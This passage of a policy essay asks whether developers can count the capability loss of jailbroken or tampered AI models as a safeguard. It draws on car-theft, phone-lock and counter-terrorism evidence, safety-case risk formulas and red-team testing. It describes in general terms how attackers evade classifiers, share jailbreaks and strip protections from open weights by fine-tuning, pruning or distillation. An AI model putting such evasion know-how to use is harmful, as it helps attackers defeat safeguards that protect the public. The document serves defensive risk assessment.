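| Compact | Volkswagen Golf | 29% |
| Mid-size | BMW 3-series | 27% |
| Executive | Mercedes E-class | 15% |

*Percentages converted from van Ours and Vollaard's logarithmic estimates.*

The immobiliser's estimated effect on thefts of executive cars is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Before the device became standard, thieves had stolen those cars about four times as often as city cars. Police investigators also said that the immobiliser mostly stopped people who wanted a joyride or a lift home after a night out. Professionals took keys from showrooms, restaurants and homes, or took the car away on a truck. If AI offenders are similar, degradation will deter casual misuse far more than misuse by people with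 a lot to gain.

Thieves took about ten years to find a way to disable the device itself, by reprogramming the car's electronics. Attackers may adapt to AI safeguards much faster. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, then rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. A model that visibly collapses gives an attacker the same kind of feedback.

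### Phones that stop working

A phone lock is more like a degraded model than an immobiliser is, because the thief gets away with the phone but can't use it. In the 12 months after Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London, according to official figures reported by MacRumors (2015).

These are simple before-and-after comparisons from cities whose officials had campaigned for such locks. In police figures from other American cities, iPhone thefts fell by only 17% in Austin and 11% in Oakland, and rose by 32% in Seattle, according to 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*. Other things were clearly affecting phone theft too, so the lock may have contributed less to the large falls than its supporters claimed.

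The evidence on displacement is limited but mildly encouraging. In New York, robberies of all mobile phones fell by 16%, according to WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015), so thieves can't have replaced every iPhone with another make. *Stop Thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft* (Ruda, Bradon and Halpern, 2014) compared thefts of Apple and Samsung phones in London for 100 days after Apple released the software that included the lock. It reports that the theft rate for Apple phones fell from about double Samsung's to about one and a half times Samsung's. A reader who checked the paper's graph disagreed, estimating that Apple thefts fell from about 155 a day to 120 while Samsung thefts stayed at 40 to 50. On either reading, thefts of Apple phones fell relative to Samsung's. If the reader is right, Samsung thefts replaced few of the Apple thefts that stopped,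 at least within 100 days.

San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, gave several reasons why thieves might still take iPhones. Older ones did not lock by default, some buyers thought they could defeat the lock, and a locked phone might sell for parts. Similarly, a stolen AI model that has lost one ability, such as its knowledge of biology, may still be useful for something else, such as writing software.

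An older phone safeguard did worse. It lets networks block a stolen handset by checking its serial number against a shared list. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, notes that an international list had existed for about twenty years, yet by 2012 only eight countries had all their networks connected to it. Thieves could sell phones in other countries that blocked few or none of them, or change the serial number. One study estimated that 5–8% of phones in use in the UK had a changed number, even though changing it had been illegal there since 2002.

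Farrell warned that remote locks might have similar problems if someone could reverse them. The list reduced a phone's value only where networks used it, so a thief with a buyer abroad lost very little. Access controls on AI models have the same weakness when only some developers adopt them.

### Terrorists and airport metal detectors

Terrorists seem to have switched to alternatives more completely than car thieves did. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. To see what else changed, Enders and Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), analyzed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by method. They modeled the number of each kind of attack as depending on recent numbers of every other kind, and tested whether these numbers shifted after governments introduced a policy.

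Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats decreased after the metal detectors were introduced, but kidnappings, assassinations and *barricade missions*, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an account of Enders's work by his own university, the University of Alabama, describes the shift to other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, as one for one.

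With one-for-one substitution, the number of complex attacks stayed about the same, but the harm may have changed, since a hijacking can endanger a whole planeload of people and a kidnapping may involve one victim. Counting incidents could therefore miss a reduction in harm, or an increase where assassinations replaced hijackings that would have ended without deaths.

The wider research on counter-terrorism is too sparse to show how typical this is. Chicago Policy Review's *The Billion Dollar Question* (2016) describes a systematic review that found only seven studies meeting its minimum standards among more than 20,000 documents. Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review of the same subject describes an almost complete absence of high-quality evaluations. According to both, metal detectors reduced hijackings, and terrorists may have moved to other methods.

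The contrast with joyriders fits the decision model. A joyrider who can't find an easy car may do something else that evening. A terrorist group is already committed to violence, and several methods would serve its purpose. If a degraded AI model doesn't give such a group the help it wants, the group may turn to another model, hire an expert or choose an attack that needs no AI. Fewer attempts to misuse the degraded model would then be weak evidence that the group had given up.

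### Where these comparisons break down

Each car thief has to defeat the immobiliser on the car in front of them, and ends up with one car. A single person who removes the protection from a model's weights can post the result for everyone. Suppose 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a lock. If these were car thieves, about one car would go missing. The chance that at least one group breaks the lock on the model is

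$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

and that group could then supply the other 99. A protection that stops 99% of attempts can therefore be excellent for cars and mediocre for weights, unless the successful group keeps its copy to itself. Jailbreaks fall somewhere in between, because people can share them but a developer can also block them.

Car thieves also run out of easy targets as owners scrap their old cars. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that replacing nearly all the cars on the road takes about 25 years, and displacement to old cars shrinks over that time. Nobody has to scrap a downloaded model, and its ability stays the same on whatever computer it runs on, though it may become less useful for attacks such as hacking as defenders improve. Unprotected models are also becoming more numerous and more capable.

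Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that the benefit of the European rule may depend on immobilisers being compulsory, because thieves would otherwise have kept finding unprotected cars for longer. In the United States, which had no such rule, only about a third of cars had an immobiliser twenty years after the device first came onto the market, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands. A single AI company that degrades its compromised models is more like one American carmaker fitting immobilisers than like the whole European car industry.

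Car theft is also so common that if a safeguard halves the risk to each of a million cars, police will see the difference within a year. Catastrophic attacks using AI are too rare for that. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine testable predictions about how the first large cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI might happen, but most of the evidence for or against them can come only from an actual attack.

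If the yearly chance of such an attack is 2% and a safeguard halves it to 1%, the chance of ten years without an attack rises from about 82% to about 90%. A decade without an attack is likely either way, so it would be very weak evidence that the safeguard worked. Counting everyday misuse instead would produce more data, but if AI offenders resemble car thieves, those who give up most readily have the least to gain, so the data would be about the wrong people.

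## Should a developer count capability loss as a safeguard?

A developer has to judge a model's risk before release, when there are no attacks to count. It can set out that judgement in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks' work towards the harm.

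Their estimate combines the number of attempts a year, $a$, the average damage from a success, $D$, the time attackers are willing to spend, and the chance of success for someone who spends that long. If $f(t)$ describes how attackers' time is distributed and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, the expected damage per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Clymer and colleagues calculate the damage in a world with the guarded model and in one without it. The difference is the *uplift*, the damage that the release adds.

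Safeguards reduce the uplift by using up attackers' time. The company pays a *red team*, people who try to get past its safeguards, and records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Let $Q$ be the number of requests a novice makes per day, and $E(r)$ the number of days it takes to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. Then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q)$$

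For example, a novice who makes 3 requests a day can make 60 requests in 20 days if there are no safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days with the guarded model to have the same chance of success as in 20 days with the unguarded one. Some attackers won't be willing to spend that long.

### Counting the same benefit twice

Capability loss lowers the chance of success, $p$. In the example safety case, graders score each answer the red team extracts on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. Red-team members learn their score and keep trying until it is high enough, so $E(r)$ already includes the extra time caused by poor answers. A developer who ran this test and then also subtracted a jailbreak tax would count the same loss twice.

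Deterrence would lower the number of attempts, $a$, but Clymer and colleagues keep that number fixed. Their model accounts for people who run out of patience partway through, but not for people who never start because they have heard about a safeguard.

A developer might want to claim both that capability loss makes attackers less likely to succeed and that it deters some of them from using the model. Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack that would do a billion dollars of damage. (The numbers are invented, and a single chance of success replaces the curve.) Each person has a 1% chance of succeeding with whatever else is available, and a 5% chance with an unguarded version of the developer's model. The time lost to safeguards reduces the 5% to 3%. The developer then finds that jailbroken answers are worse than normal ones. It had not yet counted this loss, which lowers the average chance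 to 2%. Finally, it argues that half the attackers will hear about the loss and use something else.

| What the developer counts | Extra successes per year | Extra damage (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 × (5% − 1%) = 0.8 | 800 |
| Time lost to safeguards | 20 × (3% − 1%) = 0.4 | 400 |
| Capability loss as well | 20 × (2% − 1%) = 0.2 | 200 |
| Half the attackers staying away as well | 10 × (2% − 1%) = 0.1 | 100 |

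The last row may be wrong, depending on who stays away. Suppose ten of the attackers have crude jailbreaks that reduce their chance of success to 1%, while the other ten have a better jailbreak and keep their 3% chance. The average is still 2%. The ten with crude jailbreaks are the most likely to give up on the model, but they would have gained nothing from it anyway. The ten who remain add 10 × (3% − 1%) = 0.2 successes, or 200 million dollars of damage, the same as if all twenty had stayed. A developer who claims the lower figure is counting the failures of the ten who left twice, as poor results and as deterrence.

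This overlap is likely whenever attackers weigh what they would gain, because capability loss deters them by removing that gain. Deterrence adds a separate benefit only if it keeps away people who could still have got something useful from the model, perhaps because they overestimate the loss. A developer can't tell how many such people there are by measuring the loss.

A worse mistake would be to halve the number of attempts in the guarded world but leave it at 20 in the other. The added damage would then come out as 10 × 2% − 20 × 1%, or zero, because everyone who gives up on the model is counted as having given up on the attack.

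### Does the advice against relying on jailbreak losses cover designed losses?

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* recommends that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on "a meaningful capability degradation from jailbreaks". Zhu and colleagues found that the loss shrinks as models improve and nearly disappears under the strongest attack. They also found that variants of that attack that were better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the model's answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a stricter classifier will make jailbreaks reduce the model's capabilities more.

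Zhu and colleagues say that risk assessments should not discount the help a jailbroken model gives unless the specific model, jailbreak and task have been tested. A developer with such tests could claim some credit for capability loss, but only until someone finds a better jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues assume in their worst case that once safeguards fail, the model is as useful as an unguarded one. That seems the right default when the capability loss is accidental.

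Zhu and colleagues tested only jailbreaks, so their recommendation doesn't directly cover traps, locks, missing knowledge or switching to a weaker model. Part of their reasoning also doesn't apply to these designs. Accidental capability loss shrinks as models improve, partly because better models are better at deciphering coded requests. But when a developer switches suspect requests to an older model, the loss grows as the main model improves, unless the developer upgrades the older model too.

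The rest of the reasoning applies, because attackers will look for ways around these designs too. A developer should therefore count only the designed capability loss that would remain after an attacker used the best known workaround, which may be zero.

Stolen and openly released weights also need a different safety case. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues covers models that a company runs on its own servers. It depends on the company keeping the safeguards in place and strengthening them when they fail, which the company can't do for a copy on someone else's computer.

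### The case for partial credit

Developers rarely depend on a single safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes "defense in depth", a series of protections from training to deployment. Capability loss could be one of them. If 10% of attackers get past the classifiers and half of those get answers too poor to use, 5% of attackers succeed.

That figure holds only if evading classifiers and avoiding capability loss are unrelated skills. If the same people can do both, 10% succeed and the extra layer adds no protection. The strongest jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tested did both, which is a reason to doubt that the layers are independent.

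The case for counting capability loss as a safeguard is stronger when the attackers are opportunists. Novices are more likely than experts to use a crude jailbreak and to accept a wrong answer, and this kind of safety case is about novices. But novices can also find or buy a good jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red team search social media and black markets, as real attackers could, and want its members to be more skilled than the average novice. A developer should count poor answers as a safeguard only while no better jailbreak is in circulation.

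Deterring opportunists matters for open-weight models too. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that filters released alongside a model can still deter unsophisticated actors, although anyone with the weights can switch them off. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3. But filters, traps and locks all stop deterring opportunists once an expert publishes an unprotected copy of the model.

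Capability loss can also delay misuse. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences against tampering can at best make the work "sufficiently onerous". For a model on the developer's servers, even a short delay may be useful. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attacks themselves take months. The hypothetical company had promised to respond within one month. If jailbroken answers were also less useful, it would have more time to respond.

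After an open release, delaying misuse helps only if defenders use the extra time. The developer should claim that capability loss delays misuse by a specific amount of time, and back this with tests, rather than claim that it permanently reduces risk.

### When other companies' models are less protected

The uplift calculation subtracts the damage attackers could already do with existing tools, leaving the *marginal risk*, which is the harm the new model adds. In the invented example, attackers had a 2% chance of success with the developer's model and 1% without it. If free models improve until they also give attackers a 2% chance, the damage added by the developer's model falls from $200 million a year to zero, but total expected damage stays at $400 million a year.

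There is a good argument for judging a release by its marginal risk. Strict safeguards burden honest users, and that burden is hard to justify if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for open-weight models. They recommend the most intensive testing for a release that exceeds the best closed models, standard testing for one that matches them, and lighter measures for one well below them.

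But every developer can use the same argument. Suppose two companies each offer a model that gives the 20 attackers a 3% chance of success, compared with 1% if neither model existed. If one company withdrew its model, the attackers would use the other, and the expected damage wouldn't change. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no expected damage, even though the two models together add $400 million a year.

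The same thing can happen gradually. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable, and they ask developers to review the cumulative trend. The warning also applies to their recommendation of lighter measures. A free model well below the best closed ones adds little risk when it comes out, but it may make degrading a stronger model pointless if people can use the free one instead.

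In the 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another company "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

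The check on overall risk is the most important of these conditions, but a developer could easily meet it, as the two-company example shows. If a rival's model is just as useful to attackers, weakening one's own safeguards appears to add no overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had objected to the clause. The clause may also be out of date, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the framework was being rewritten.

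Anthropic has moved towards taking rivals into account. Its original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its stated reason is that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

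The policy does set some minimum protections that don't depend on rivals. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers whether a model could replace scarce experts a team would otherwise need. The baseline, given in a footnote, is a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

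With a fixed comparison of this kind, a developer could not use the excuse that free models have caught up. In the invented example, the calculation would keep the chance of success without the developer's model at 1% and the added damage at 200 million dollars, however good free models became. But the damage figure would no longer show how much harm the developer could prevent by withholding its model, so a developer could publish both this figure and one based on current free models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi similarly describes Anthropic's new Risk Reports as a place to be candid about models that are dangerous in absolute terms but add little to the danger from rivals' models.

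### What honest users pay

A safeguard triggered by suspicious behaviour will mostly affect honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 conversations in 10 million are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging one honest conversation in a thousand. It would flag about 10,000 honest conversations, so about 99% of the conversations sent to a weaker model would be honest.

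Someone who sees a notice and gets a slightly weaker answer loses little, but a vaccine researcher who gets a worse answer without a notice may waste weeks in the laboratory.

The designs differ in whom they affect and in whether the developer can make exceptions:

| Design | Honest users most affected | Can the developer exempt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a weaker model | People whose harmless requests look dangerous | Yes, after vetting them |
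| Self-destruction | People who retrain the model on sensitive subjects | Only by giving them an unprotected copy |
| Key lock | People without the key or suitable hardware | Yes, by giving them both |
| Costly retraining | Everyone who adapts the model | Only by giving them an unlocked copy |
| Removed knowledge | Specialists in the missing subject | Only by offering them another model |

Anthropic's policy includes exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users. This helps researchers who can prove who they are and what they do, but it also makes their accounts worth stealing. An unprotected copy of the weights is a greater risk, because the developer can't revoke access to it.

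The added cost of adapting a model may be the hardest burden to justify. Tse and colleagues list benefits of adapting open-weight models, including better support for neglected languages, private use on local computers, and safety research that requires access to the weights. Many of the people who adapt models for these purposes have little money. If a lock makes retraining six times as expensive, a small university group may abandon its project while a well-funded attacker pays the difference.

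Some designs, including SEAM on one of the models tested, also make the model less accurate for people who never trigger the protection. A developer should count such losses against the safeguard, especially if the safeguard prevents little harm because a free substitute is available.

### Tests to pass before claiming credit

A developer that wants to include capability loss in a safety case would need to do at least the following:

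1. Measure the loss under the attack that preserves the most ability, not the average attack. The tests should include long tasks as well as questions.
2. Try every practical route around the design. For open weights, Tse and colleagues list fine-tuning, direct editing, pruning (removing parts of the model), merging it with another model, and distillation, among others. The attackers in these tests should know how the protection works.
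3. Use testers who gain from breaking the safeguard. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them for success and making sure they hold no shares in the company.
4. Compare the compromised model with the best substitute, including an unprotected model used together with the guarded one.
5. Check whether attackers notice wrong answers. Clymer and colleagues describe a version of their test in which red-team members don't know the right answer and pay a heavy penalty for each wrong one they submit, much as a novice would lose time by acting on it.
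6. Measure false triggers, the loss in normal use, and how well the model still learns harmless tasks.
7. Leave the number of attempts unchanged unless there is separate evidence that people stayed away. That evidence should also cover what they did instead.

The developer would then have to repeat the tests as jailbreaks and free models improve. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously while a model is in use, so that the developer can strengthen its safeguards or restrict access before the risk passes the limit. A developer that has released open weights can't recall the model if later tests show that the original estimate was too optimistic. Any credit claimed for capability loss before release should therefore allow for attacks and substitutes that don't yet exist.
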